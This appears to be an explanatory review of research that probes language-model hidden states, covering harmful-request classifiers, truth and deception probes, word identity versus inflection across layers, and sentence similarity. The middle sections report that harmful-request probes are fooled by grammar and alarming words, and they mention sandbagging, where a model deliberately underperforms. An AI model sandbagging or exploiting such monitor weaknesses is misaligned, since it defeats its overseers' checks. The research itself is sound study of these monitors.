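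The Bloom study has no embedding baseline, but it shows how early a probe can decode the levels. Accuracy passed 90% at layer 2 of 36 in Qwen and layer 4 of 32 in Llama, but not until layer 11 in Gemma. Two layers can combine a verb with its neighbours, but they are probably not enough to work out how much thought a question demands.

In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) trained probes on 1,600 requests to an AI assistant to predict whether each request needs outside information, whether it needs processing such as arithmetic, and whether it changes anything in the outside world. On ordinary test requests, the probes got all three right 92.5% to 94.8% of the time, and text-only classifiers 83% to 86%. To separate category from wording, they then tested both on 220 requests with misleading wording. In one, the user asks how many cables a report called "Current Stock"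 lists. The title suggests a live inventory, but the request itself gives the number. The probes' accuracy fell to between 58% and 62%, and the text-only classifiers' to between 36% and 39%.

The probes had therefore learned more than the baselines, but they still depended heavily on wording. When the wording was meant to disguise a property, the Llama probes identified that property with 97% accuracy for changes to the outside world, 73% for outside information and 67% for processing. The category with the highest accuracy was also the closest to the wording, because the labelling rule defined changes to the outside world by the explicit verbs in the request.

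### Harmful requests in new datasets

The Bloom study pooled its two collections before splitting them into training and test questions, so a cue found in only one collection could help the probe on the test questions too. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), a study of classifiers for malicious prompts, measures this effect by holding out one whole dataset at a time. Ordinary cross-validation, which mixes the datasets, overstated accuracy by 8 to 16 points. A classifier could also identify a prompt's dataset with 89% accuracy from the model's hidden states alone.

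Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, found much larger drops. They trained linear classifiers to separate harmful from harmless requests, using the last token's hidden state at the last layer of seven models. The harmless requests came from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions, and the harmful ones from one of two other collections. The table gives the range of accuracies across models and training sets:

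| Test data | Correct answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out requests from the training datasets | Harmful or harmless | 98.8–100% |
| Dolly | All harmless | 79.2–95.2% |
| HarmBench | All harmful | 0.0–30.5% |
| AdvBench | All harmful | 0.4–43.4% |

Random guessing would give about 50% accuracy on each of the last three datasets. An accuracy near zero means the probe classified nearly every harmful request as harmless. Grammar may be part of the reason. The harmful requests used in training are mostly questions, while HarmBench and AdvBench consist mostly of commands, as does Alpaca. A probe that had learned to classify questions as harmful and commands as harmless would fail in this way.

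Other tests suggest that the probes respond to wording. On familiar data, simple n-gram classifiers scored between 84% and 100%, mostly above 95%, so the probes could have relied on wording alone, though this doesn't show that they did. In a more direct test, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of requests with something innocent while keeping the grammar and length. The probes labelled only 8% to 37% of these rewritten requests as harmless. When GPT-4o then paraphrased the innocent requests, the figure rose to between 83% and 100%. The probes also wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of innocent questions that contained alarming words, such as how to "kill" a Python process.

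The rewriting was not perfectly controlled. GPT-4o had to choose innocent words that resembled the originals, which can produce odd sentences, and paraphrasing changes many features of a text at once. The results show that the probes relied on phrasing, but not which features of the phrasing mattered. Probes at the first layer scored 94% to 98% on familiar data, which also suggests that the task needed little more than the words.

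A probe's success on a new dataset rules out cues found only in the training data, but not cues that both datasets share. Running the same transfer test on the text-only baseline can expose shared cues. Garg did this for published probes that classify statements as true or false. On statements comparing two numbers, a baseline using only n-grams scored 97% to 99%, so a good probe score there means little. But when Garg trained on the number comparisons and tested on statements about Spanish–English translations, the n-gram baseline fell to 49%, while the published probes reached 97%. The probes therefore weren't relying on a pattern that the n-gram baseline could transfer between the two subjects.

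### Training on one vocabulary and testing on another

In *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe on one vocabulary, tested it on another with no words in common, and then swapped the two. The categories were six patterns of repetition: AABA, AABB, ABAA, ABAB, ABBA and ABBB. For example, ABBA might appear as "cat dog dog cat" in one vocabulary and "oil pig pig oil" in the other. They made 20 inputs per pattern in each vocabulary, each containing two complete examples of the pattern and the first three words of a third.

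A token's embedding can persist in the residual stream, so a probe at a late layer may be reading that embedding. Zhang and colleagues therefore probed the difference between the hidden states before and after a layer, which is what the layer adds.

A second probe tried to identify the last visible word from the same differences. In Qwen3-8B, the pattern transferred between vocabularies best in the middle layers, where the word was harder to recover. Four other models showed broadly the same trend, though it was less smooth in Gemma. The two results can be compared only by their trends across layers, because the word probe worked within one vocabulary and on compressed vectors.

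The test rules out memorised words as an explanation for the transfer, but simpler cues could still explain it. The unfinished example shows only AAB, ABA or ABB, and two of the six patterns begin with each. A probe that read only the repetition among those three words could therefore be right half the time, compared with one time in six for guessing. To do better, it would need information from the complete examples, but it might still use signals that do not depend on vocabulary, such as "this word also appeared two places earlier". Whether such a signal counts as an abstract rule depends partly on how the term is defined.

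The hidden state can still carry a word's identity from earlier layers when a middle layer adds little information about it. A low score on word identity therefore doesn't mean that the model has discarded the word. The result supports the view that different layers add different kinds of information, but it doesn't show that the hidden state as a whole becomes more abstract.

*Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) reports a similar test with a less artificial category, the direction of cause and effect. Probes trained on prompts about real things scored 0.84 to 0.91 on prompts with invented words. This makes real-world vocabulary an unlikely explanation, but the two sets of prompts could still share sentence patterns that indicate the answer.

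Matched pairs can control for sentence patterns as well. "The dog chased the cat" and "The cat chased the dog" have the same words and grammar but different chasers. A probe that relies only on what the two sentences share must give the same answer to both, so it gets one right and one wrong. *Before the Choice* (2026) uses this design for a model that chooses between paths. In one imaginary world, the first of two places leads to a reward and the second to a dead end. In the paired world, the places swap roles, while the labels and the chosen action stay the same.

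Even a matched pair can't separate the category from whatever else changes with it. In the dog and cat sentences, word order also changes, so a probe could succeed by checking which animal comes first. Adding passive sentences, where the chaser comes second, would separate the chaser's role from its position. A probe could also memorise particular pairs of words, which is why some later studies of semantic roles test on pairs the probe has never seen.

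### A missing category or a badly chosen direction

When a probe fails to transfer, the model may still represent the category. The toy probe failed because it gave too much weight to the cue, even though the category coordinate was present. Wang and colleagues asked three of the models in the harmful-request study to classify requests, and the models were right 96.5% to 100% of the time, including on HarmBench and AdvBench. The researchers concluded that the probes were at fault rather than the models' understanding. That is plausible, but asking the question also changes the input. A model might work out whether a request is harmful only when asked, in which case the hidden states that the probes read need not contain the answer.

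Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Confidence Manifold* that a probe for telling correct answers from incorrect ones can fail on a new dataset because its direction is wrong, even when the model's representations contain the relevant information. A probe trained on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, had an AUROC of only 0.18 to 0.47 on another dataset, HaluEval. A new probe trained on HaluEval reached 0.99, and the two probes' directions were almost perpendicular, with a cosine of 0.08.

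These results alone don't establish that. If each dataset had its own cue for correct answers, a probe trained on either one would do well on that dataset and fail on the other, and the two probes' directions would differ. Interpreting the 0.99 would require a text-only baseline on HaluEval. The angle between the probe directions doesn't settle the question either, since *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026) reports partial transfer between datasets whose probe directions had cosines of only about 0.2 to 0.4.

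A direction is better evidence of categorical content when it is chosen without any examples from the test dataset. Cho and colleagues trained probes on several datasets together and tested them on one they had left out. For five instruction-tuned models, average AUROC rose from 0.39–0.66 with TruthfulQA alone to 0.73–0.91. For three GPT-2 models, it stayed between 0.50 and 0.56. The larger models' hidden states therefore contained a direction that worked across datasets, but training on TruthfulQA alone was not enough to find it. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that a probe trained on every domain does well on all of them, but this is weaker evidence because the training data included examples from each test domain and the probe could be adding up several unrelated cues.

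Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, looked for a better probe direction within a single training set. They trained a probe on role-played deception in Llama-3.1-8B and tested it on three other kinds of deception, where it scored AUROCs of 0.61 to 0.87. They then restricted the hidden states to the 100 directions along which the role-play data varied most. Probes trained on the other kinds of deception within this space scored 0.87 to 0.95, so the restricted states still contained enough information to tell deceptive from honest answers.

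Next, a language model read examples for each of the 100 directions and picked out 19 that seemed likely to matter beyond role-play. Limiting a probe trained only on role-play to those 19 raised its score from 0.71 to 0.88 on reports about insider trading, but only from 0.61 to 0.66 on sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms. The insider trading result is good evidence that the original probe used a poor direction, but the sandbagging result leaves that question largely open.

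The most direct way to distinguish the two explanations is to train a new probe on data in which the cue is uninformative. If "design" is equally common in both kinds of question, the cue's weight in the toy example becomes log(50/50), which is zero, and the new probe reaches 80%. If the category coordinate contained only noise, the new probe would stay at 50%. For harmful requests, the training data would need harmless requests with the same grammar and the same alarming words, and a text-only classifier should do badly on this data. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) shows how much the training data can matter. Ordinary probes read a digit from a Qwen model with only 15% to 18% accuracy, while a probe built from minimal pairs (inputs that differ in one detail) reached about 90%.

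If the new probe also fails, the category may still be present in a nonlinear form or at another layer. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) reports that in Gemma-2-2b, a small nonlinear probe carried over to a new token position much better than any linear one. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) shows that the layer matters. Probes trained on simple factual statements were almost perfect on similar statements from layer 4 onwards. When "not" was added to those statements, probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0, so they ranked nearly every false statement above the true ones. Probes from the middle layers, with the same training, handled the negated statements well.

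## Word identity and inflection across 25 models

Single words also have categories. "Walked" and "jumped" are both in the past tense, while "walk" and "walked" are forms of the same verb, so a researcher can label each word for both its grammatical form and its identity. Li and Subramani, in a July 2026 paper at the language-processing conference ACL, probed 25 transformers for both labels. Grammatical form stayed linearly decodable at every depth, while word identity was easy to decode in early layers and harder in later ones. The contrast suggests that models keep the category and gradually drop the detail, although part of it comes from the two probes having very different tasks.

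### Two labels for each word

Each word's identity label is its lemma, or dictionary form, so "walk", "walks" and "walked" all have the label "walk". This is slightly more abstract than the exact word because it leaves out the ending. The label for grammatical form is the inflection. The study uses eight inflections for English: singular and plural for nouns; base form, past and third person for verbs; and positive, comparative and superlative for adjectives ("small", "smaller", "smallest").

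The models range from BERT Base, an early transformer with 110 million parameters trained to fill in hidden words, to Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Li and Subramani tested 20 of them on English. For Chinese, German, French, Russian and Turkish, they used only models trained on the language being tested. The English data contain 54,816 words, with 11,720 distinct forms and 7,848 lemmas. Li and Subramani used 70% of the words for training, 10% for choosing settings and 20% for testing, with the same mix of inflections in each part. The same word can appear in both the training and test data.

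Their linear probe was a ridge regression, whose weights come from a single formula:

W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ XᵀY

X holds one hidden state per row, and Y has a 1 in the column of the correct label and zeros elsewhere. The small constant λ, here 0.01, keeps the weights from growing too large. These are the accuracies in percent for five of the English models, by depth:

| Model | Label | Bottom | 25% | 50% | 75% | Top |
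|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT Base | Lemma | 85.8 | 77.3 | 66.5 | 56.4 | 50.7 |
| | Inflection | 93.4 | 97.1 | 97.7 | 96.6 | 95.1 |
| DeBERTa-v3-Large | Lemma | 91.4 | 80.5 | 67.3 | 48.2 | 30.9 |
| | Inflection | 93.9 | 98.2 | 97.2 | 96.0 | 95.5 |
| Pythia-6.9B | Lemma | 98.0 | 92.8 | 86.5 | 82.9 | 77.2 |
| | Inflection | 94.2 | 98.2 | 97.4 | 96.6 | 95.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Lemma | 86.4 | 79.4 | 79.6 | 81.6 | 74.9 |
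| | Inflection | 91.2 | 97.1 | 97.4 | 97.6 | 96.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Lemma | 91.6 | 95.2 | 76.9 | 80.8 | 78.1 |
| | Inflection | 91.5 | 97.7 | 96.6 | 97.3 | 95.8 |

Lemma accuracy was lower at the top than at the bottom in all 20 English models, but the size of the drop varied widely. DeBERTa, a later relative of BERT, lost 60 points, while Llama lost only 11. In several of the newer models, lemma accuracy partly recovered in the later layers. At the top of Llama, the probes still picked the right lemma out of thousands three times in four, which suggests that the model had not discarded the word.

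In some languages the lemma is hard to decode at the bottom layer too. For Russian, probe accuracy on Qwen2.5-7B was 31.5% at the bottom layer, 96.0% a quarter of the way up and 69.6% at the top. The low starting figure is probably because Li and Subramani represented each word by its last token. If Qwen splits a Russian word into several tokens, the last token's vector contains no information about the others until attention adds it. For a small model trained only on Russian, accuracy at the bottom layer was 89.6%.

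### Eight labels against 7,848

The lemma probe chooses among nearly a thousand times as many labels as the inflection probe. To see how much this can matter, suppose that a probe computes one score per label. The correct label's score has a certain average, every other label's score averages zero, and each score has independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1.

| Average score of the correct label | Accuracy with 8 labels | Accuracy with 7,848 labels |
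|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99.9% | 88% |
| 4 | 98.6% | 58% |

In each row, the signal is equally strong for both tasks. When it weakens from 5 to 4, the eight-label probe loses about one point and the other probe loses 30. A model in which both properties weaken at the same rate could therefore produce a flat line for inflection and a falling one for the lemma.

Lemmas also have far fewer training examples than inflections. An average English lemma occurs seven times in the data, with about five of those in the training part, while an average inflection has about 4,800 training examples. Li and Subramani found that rarer labels got lower accuracy in both tasks. Superlatives make up only 0.5% of the English words, which leaves about 200 for training, still 40 times as many as the average lemma has. Averaged over layers, linear probes got between 63% and 91% of superlatives right, depending on the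 model, compared with 97% to 99% of plurals. Superlatives usually have an obvious ending, so the lower accuracy is more likely due to the shortage of examples than to any difficulty in representing them.

The inflection task is also easier than it sounds, because the eight labels include the part of speech. A probe that only distinguished nouns, verbs and adjectives, and guessed the most common form of each, would be 73% accurate on the English data.

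### What the random labels add

Li and Subramani did not equalise the number of labels or the number of examples per label between the lemma and inflection tasks, but they ran Hewitt and Liang's control task and reported selectivity for both. For inflection, the control task happens to be a fairer comparison than the lemma task, because it depends on word identity but has the same eight labels and the same size of probe as the inflection task.

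Subtracting the reported selectivity from the reported accuracy gives the control score, which is the probe's accuracy on random labels. In Pythia-6.9B this score fell from 92.5% at the bottom layer to 46.9% at the top. In Llama it fell from 87.1% to 46.5%, and in BERT Base from 58.6% to 34.2%. It fell by between 20 and 46 points across all 20 English models, while accuracy on the real inflections stayed between roughly 90% and 98%. So word identity becomes harder for a linear probe to use even when the number of labels is fixed. This is better evidence for the main pattern than the lemma curves are.

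More labels don't always make a probe's task harder, which complicates the objection about label counts. At the top of Pythia, the probe did much better with 7,848 lemmas (77.2%) than with eight random labels (46.9%). Each random label covers about 1,500 unrelated word forms but gets only one row of weights, while the lemma probe uses a separate row for each lemma. This is one more reason not to read the gap between two accuracies as a difference in how much a model stores.

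Selectivity needs to be interpreted differently for lemmas, because the lemma task consists mostly of recognising individual words. Li and Subramani treat low selectivity as a sign of memorisation, and lemma selectivity was below 19 points in every English model. But English has only about 1.5 forms per lemma in these data, so the real task differs from the control mainly in giving "walk" and "walked" the same label. The Chinese data have 11,237 forms for 11,184 lemmas, so the control is almost the same task with the labels renamed, and linear selectivity was practically zero even where lemma accuracy reached 98%.

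For inflection, the control matters most in the lowest layers. At the bottom of Pythia, the probe scored 94.2% on real inflections and 92.5% on random ones, so it could have got nearly all of its accuracy by memorising words. Inflection accuracy was high at every saved stage of Pythia's training, including the first, saved after one training step. But selectivity rose during training, and this rise is the result that points to a learned category. Lemma accuracy declined with training in both Pythia and OLMo-2-7B.

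A stricter test would train the inflection probe on some lemmas and test it on others, with irregular forms such as "sang" among the test words so that the probe could not succeed by detecting only the ending "-ed".

Shen and colleagues compare the two kinds of property on a common scale by reversing the probe, so that it predicts the hidden state from a list of features. The error of this encoding probe is the share of variation in the hidden states that it leaves unexplained. They remove one group of features, refit the probe and measure how much the error grows. In BERT, the error grew when they removed grammatical features, such as part of speech and position in the sentence's syntax tree, even though the probe still had a vector for each word. It grew more when they removed the word vectors. Grammar therefore contributes something to BERT's hidden states that word identity does not,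 although word identity contributes more. That ranking is less secure than the finding that grammar makes its own contribution, because groups with more or richer features have an advantage, as Shen and colleagues acknowledge. They did not test inflection separately.

These results support the one-sided form of claim 2, in which word identity becomes harder to decode in deeper layers while grammatical category stays easy to decode. They do not bear on claim 3, because Li and Subramani did not compare the directions of their two probes. Probe accuracy for two properties can change differently across layers even if the properties share directions within each layer.

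### A nonlinear probe with a bottleneck

Li and Subramani also trained an MLP with 64 hidden units. For inflection, it was about as accurate as the linear probe but usually less selective. Halfway up BERT Base, for example, the MLP had 98.3% accuracy and a selectivity of 41.6 points, while the linear probe had 97.7% accuracy and a selectivity of 55.6 points. A linear probe seems to be enough for inflection, as it was for part of speech in ELMo.

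The paper concludes that lemma information becomes increasingly nonlinear in later layers. The middle-layer results are consistent with this, since the MLP scored higher than the linear probe in 18 of the 20 English models. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, it scored 90.1% and the linear probe 61.0%. So at least some of the apparent loss of word identity is a change from linear to nonlinear encoding. At the top layer, however, the MLP scored lower than the linear probe in 13 of the 20 models, including Qwen2.5-7B, where it scored 50.6% and the linear probe 78.1%.

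The sizes of the probes may explain this. On hidden states of 4,096 numbers, these are the approximate numbers of weights:

| Task | Linear probe | MLP |
|---|---|---|
| Inflection, 8 labels | 33,000 | 263,000 |
| Lemma, 7,848 labels | 32 million | 764,000 |

The MLP is eight times larger than the linear probe for inflection but about 40 times smaller for lemmas, because it reduces each hidden state to 64 numbers before choosing among thousands of words. This bottleneck may explain why the MLP sometimes does worse than the linear probe on lemmas. Where it does better despite the bottleneck, as in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, the result is fairly good evidence of nonlinear storage.

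### Attention outputs and compressed middle layers

Li and Subramani averaged the outputs of each layer's attention heads, the parallel units that make up its attention component, and probed the average to see where in a layer the information sits. Probes on the residual stream were consistently more accurate for both labels. This was expected because the stream still carries the word's embedding, and averaging the heads may obscure what each head contributes. The comparison can't show which component computes the inflection.

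They also measured how compressed the hidden states are by counting the principal components needed to cover 90% of the variation. Principal components are perpendicular directions, ordered by how much of the variation lies along them. In the middle layers of Pythia-6.9B, Qwen2.5-1.5B and the three GPT-2 models, one component was enough. Llama-3.1-8B needed 2,051 of its 4,096.

Probes recovered inflection with 95.9% accuracy in the middle of Qwen2.5-1.5B, even though one component accounts for most of the variation there. The model has a few coordinates with very large values, up to about 8,000, whereas Llama's largest are around 30 to 40. Suppose one coordinate has a standard deviation of 1,000 and the other 1,535 have a standard deviation of 1. The first then accounts for 1,000,000 / 1,001,535, or 99.8%, of the variation, but every word could still be identifiable from the rest. Compression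 of this kind is therefore weak evidence that a model has lost detail.

The published abstract reports that steering, which means changing a property by adding a vector to the hidden state, works less well in strongly compressed middle layers even though probe accuracy stays high. The detailed results in the appendix give little support to this. Li and Subramani built a vector for each inflection by taking the average hidden state of its words and subtracting λ times the average for the other inflections, where λ here is the strength of the contrast. When they added these vectors to the hidden states of 1,000 test words, the probe's prediction changed 98% to 100% of the time at every depth in most models. The one clear exception was about three quarters of the way through the layers of DeBERTa, which is not among the models with a one-component middle.

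The steering test also measures only whether the inflection probe's prediction changes. A change is not surprising, since the added vector comes from the same class averages that the probe has learned to tell apart. Supporting Claim 4 would require showing that the lemma stayed the same and that the model then wrote, say, "walked" instead of "walks". Li and Subramani did not measure the models' output, and they list this as a limitation.

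### The pipeline picture from BERT

Li and Subramani compare their results with an older account of how transformers organize language. In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) likened BERT's layers to the stages of traditional language software, which tags parts of speech, then parses the sentence, then identifies who did what to whom and which expressions refer to the same thing.

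They trained a series of probes for each task. The first could use only the embeddings, the next could also use layer 1, and so on up to layer 24. If Δ is the improvement that a layer brings, the task's expected layer is

sum of (layer × Δ) / sum of Δ

With gains of 6 points at layer 1, 3 at layer 2 and 1 at layer 3, the average layer weighted by gain is (6 + 6 + 3) / 10 = 1.5. Parts of speech came earliest, followed by phrases, grammatical dependencies, semantic roles and coreference. The order held only on average. In a sentence about a baseball player who "smoked Toronto", the probes first classified Toronto as a city, then as a team after they had identified its role in the sentence. *What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) reports roughly the same order in a Dutch and a multilingual BERT, though the order was less clear in a closer look at part-of-speech tagging.

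Part of the order may come from the test examples. Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021), in *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, sorted the examples by context length, the distance between the first and last token that a prediction involves. Dependencies had a lower expected layer than named entities at every length, but the order reversed when the dependency examples were long and the entity examples were short. By varying the mix of lengths, they could produce 196 different orders of the seven tasks they tested.

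The newer results agree with the pipeline picture in the lower layers, where word identity is easiest to read. Li and Subramani did not probe for sentence structure or meaning, so their results neither confirm nor refute the rest. The flat curve for inflection is also compatible with the pipeline. Tenney and colleagues measured when a property becomes available to a probe that keeps all the lower layers, so a property that appears at layer 2 and lasts to the top counts as early. Li and Subramani probed each layer separately, which shows whether the property lasts. Inflection does, so if there is a pipeline, its later stages add to what the earlier stages produced without replacing it.

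## Wording and meaning in sentence representations

Word identity becomes harder to decode in deeper layers while inflection stays easy, but both are properties of single words. For whole sentences, a plausible hypothesis is that deeper layers represent meaning in place of wording. If so, sentences with the same meaning would end up close together, and sentences with similar wording but different meanings would move apart.

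In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) found that shared words cause errors at every layer. They also found that both wording and meaning become harder to read from the model's representations around the middle of the network.

### A test with three sentences

Their main test uses an anchor sentence, a paraphrase of it, and a distractor that keeps most of the anchor's words but changes its meaning. For example:

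- Anchor: "A motorcycle is parked inside of a building."
- Paraphrase: "The building contains the parked motorcycle."
- Distractor: "A motorcycle is parked outside of a building."

At each layer, the researchers turn every sentence into one vector, either by averaging the hidden states of its tokens or by taking the last token's hidden state. They rescale the vectors to length 1 and measure the distance D between each pair. For vectors of length 1, D² = 2 − 2 × cosine, so a small distance means a high cosine. The model passes on a triplet if

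D(anchor, paraphrase) < the smaller of D(anchor, distractor) and D(paraphrase, distractor)

and the success rate is the share of triplets it passes. With three random vectors, each pair is equally likely to be the closest, so the success rate would be one third.

A vector that only counted words would fail on the motorcycle example because it would place the anchor closer to the distractor than to the paraphrase. The anchor and distractor differ in one word out of eight, so their cosine is 0.90 and their distance is 0.45. The anchor and paraphrase share only "motorcycle", "parked" and "building", so their cosine is 0.34 and their distance is 1.15.

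The motorcycle example comes from SugarCrepe++, a set of 4,752 caption triplets whose distractors replace or swap an object, an attribute or a relation. The other dataset, CounterFact, consists of unfinished factual statements. One anchor is "Justin Fleming was originally from", with the paraphrase "Justin Fleming was native to" and the distractor "Andrew Durante is originally from". Rizwan and colleagues used 5,000 CounterFact items with 25 triplets each, for a total of 125,000 triplets.

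They tested pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3. They also tested two embedding models, Qwen3-Embedding-8B and a KaLM model built on Gemma 3, which have had extra training to place texts with similar meanings close together.

In Llama and Gemma, the errors became less common in later layers but never disappeared, and on SugarCrepe++ they were still frequent near the top. Instruction tuning made little difference in the lower half of the network and helped somewhat in the upper half. The embedding models were almost perfect on CounterFact, where the person's name is enough to pick out the paraphrase. On SugarCrepe++, they did well when the distractor changed the main object but poorly when it changed only an attribute or a relation, as "outside" does.

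BERTScore is a common measure of summary quality that compares texts through a model's hidden states. For each of 500 documents, Rizwan and colleagues had a language model reuse the document's words in a text about something else. BERTScore rated these texts at least as highly as the real summaries in 64% of cases. BARTScore, which relies on the probability a model assigns to the text, did so in 20%.

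Shared words may not explain all of the triplet errors. "Inside of a building" and "outside of a building" also share a grammatical structure, while the paraphrase rearranges the sentence. In *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026) compared sentences that share a sequence of parts of speech but little else, such as "The weary traveler stopped at an inn" and "A clever fox hid behind a bush". They used DeepSeek-V3, a 671-billion-parameter model, and a similarity score that is 0 for unrelated sentences and at most 1. When they joined the token vectors end to end, the score stayed above 0.7 at every layer. Some of what Rizwan and colleagues call lexical influence could therefore come from grammar, which is itself a category that many sentences share.

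### Token identity and meaning by depth

To measure how much of the wording a probe can recover, Rizwan and colleagues trained one at each layer to name the token at each position. The probe first transforms the hidden state h:

z = Wh + b

Here z has the same dimension as h, so W is square. The score for each token in the vocabulary is the cosine between z and that token's input embedding, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. W starts as the identity matrix, which leaves h unchanged, and a weak penalty discourages large changes from the identity.

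An ordinary linear probe would need a separate row of weights for each token, or about 390 million weights for the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. This probe uses a single transformation, W, with about 9 million. Because the embeddings are fixed, it can also identify tokens that never occurred in its training text, which was at most 3,000 passages of 50 tokens. But it succeeds only if the same transformation brings all the tokens back towards their embeddings. A low score may mean that token identity is encoded in a different linear form, which a less restricted probe could still detect.

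The probe was most accurate in the earliest layers and least accurate across a broad range of middle layers. Its accuracy then partly recovered before falling again near the top. The accuracy of Li and Subramani's lemma probes also partly recovered in the later layers of several newer models, so word identity does not become steadily harder to decode with depth.

The researchers tested for meaning using tasks from MTEB, the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark. Some tasks use only the distances between sentence vectors. In retrieval, the text closest to a query should be the one that answers it, and in semantic textual similarity, the distances should agree with human ratings. Others involve training a small classifier on the vectors, for example to sort bank customers' questions by subject.

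| Type of task | Scores from early to late layers |
|---|---|
| Classification, pair classification, retrieval, textual similarity | Rise, dip around the middle, recover near the top |
| Clustering | Generally rise, unevenly |
| Reranking | Nearly constant |

The embedding models were a partial exception. Their scores stayed level or rose slowly over the middle layers, then climbed sharply. The best layers for all models were usually among the last few, though not always the very last.

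Rizwan and colleagues place the dip at 40% to 60% of the network's depth. They also trained linear probes to tell which sense of a word a sentence uses, choosing among the 1,000 most frequent senses. In both versions of Gemma, accuracy on this task also dipped in the middle layers, and it was no higher in the later layers than in the early ones.

In these models, the scores for wording and meaning fall over roughly the same layers and then recover together. This is evidence against a single crossover point, because if meaning simply replaced wording, one score would rise as the other fell. A weaker form of claim 2 is still possible, since token identity is clearest in the bottom layers and most semantic scores are best near the top.

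### Why similarity and a probe can disagree

Token identity is hardest to decode with a probe in the middle layers, yet shared wording causes the most errors in the triplet test there. These results are compatible because the triplet test relies on distances between vectors, and a distance uses a vector differently than a probe does.

Suppose a sentence vector has three coordinates. The first two depend on the wording, and the third is 1 if the motorcycle is inside and −1 if it is outside:

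- Anchor: (4, 0, 1)
- Paraphrase: (0, 4, 1)
- Distractor: (4, 0, −1)

The triplet test fails because the anchor has a cosine similarity of 0.88 with the distractor but only 0.06 with the paraphrase. Yet a linear probe for "inside" is right every time using only the third coordinate. Cosine similarity depends most on the largest coordinates, while a probe can be trained to detect a small one. A failed triplet test therefore does not prove that the vector lacks the meaning.

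The opposite disagreement is also possible. An anchor and its distractor are nearly identical inputs, so their hidden states are likely to stay close even in layers where a probe can't identify the tokens. To identify a token, the probe has to distinguish it from more than 100,000 others. Similarly, two photographs of almost the same scene still look alike when blurred, even if nobody can name the objects in them.

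Acevedo and colleagues provide some evidence that grammatical form makes it harder to identify sentences with similar meanings from their vectors. They averaged the vectors of sentences with the same grammatical pattern and removed the direction of that average from each sentence's vector. At the best layer, the correct paraphrase was among the three nearest candidates 90% of the time, up from 85% before the removal.

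Comparing two meanings is harder than reading one. Deng (2026), in *Computation Over Geometry*, used pairs of sentences with heavily overlapping words, some of them paraphrases and some not. An illustration would be "the train from Rome to Milan" against "the train from Milan to Rome". Deng matched the word overlap in the two groups, so that overlap alone could not give the answer away. The scores below are AUROC, where 0.5 is guessing:

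| Method | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine of two separate vectors | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Linear probe on their products and differences | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Linear probe on the two vectors side by side | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Linear probe after the model reads both sentences together | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.94 |

In the last row, the model processes both sentences in one input, and the probe gets only the final token's hidden state. Replacing the second sentence with an unrelated one brings the score back to about 0.5, so the probe isn't relying on a cue in the first sentence.

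Deng concludes that a model computes sameness of meaning when it reads the pair, and that cosine or a linear probe cannot recover it from separate sentence vectors. The third row is weak support for this, because a linear probe on the two vectors side by side would score at chance even if each vector had a perfect coordinate for meaning. In the motorcycle example, two sentences agree if their third coordinates are (1, 1) or (−1, −1) and disagree if they are (1, −1) or (−1, 1), and no straight line can separate these two groups.

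The second row is a fairer test, because multiplying the two third coordinates gives 1 for agreement and −1 for disagreement. It could still miss a meaning direction spread over many coordinates, since Deng multiplies each coordinate only by its counterpart. Nonlinear classifiers did extract some evidence from the separate vectors about whether two meanings match, but only after the training set grew from about 1,200 pairs to 49,000. An MLP then reached 0.72 to 0.75.

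### A high-dimensional middle phase

Other researchers say that meaning first forms in the middle layers. In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) measured the intrinsic dimension of the hidden states in five models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters each. Intrinsic dimension is roughly the number of independent ways in which nearby points can differ. A crumpled sheet of paper, for example, takes up three dimensions but has an intrinsic dimension of two.

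The estimate is based on how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance from a point. In d dimensions, the number of points within a distance r grows roughly as r to the power d, so reaching twice as many neighbours means going about 2^(1/d) times as far. The dimension is about 2 if the 64th neighbour is 1.41 times as far away as the 32nd, and about 20 if it is 1.035 times as far away.

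Cheng and colleagues took random 20-word passages from books, Wikipedia and a large mixed collection of text, and measured the intrinsic dimension of the last token's hidden states. It was in the tens, although each hidden state has 4,096 numbers. In four of the five models, it rose to a peak that began around layer 6 or 7 of 32 and mostly ended by layer 20. In the fifth, OPT, the peak ran from about layer 17 to 23. The peaks disappeared when the words were shuffled, and Pythia developed its peak only during training, so the peak seems to depend on learned structure in the text.

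The researchers then trained probes on five tasks from the benchmark by Conneau and colleagues, which is part of a collection called SentEval:

| Task | Type | What the probe must predict |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence Length | Surface | Which length range the sentence falls in |
| Word Content | Surface | Which of 1,000 listed words it contains |
| Bigram Shift | Syntactic | Whether two neighbouring words have been swapped |
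| Odd Man Out | Semantic | Whether a random word has replaced one of the originals |
| Coordination Inversion | Semantic | Whether two joined clauses are in the wrong order |

Accuracy on the two surface tasks fell during the peak, though accuracy on Word Content partly recovered afterwards. Accuracy on the other three tasks reached or approached its maximum during the peak and then generally stayed there. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the peak marks the model's first full linguistic abstraction of the input.

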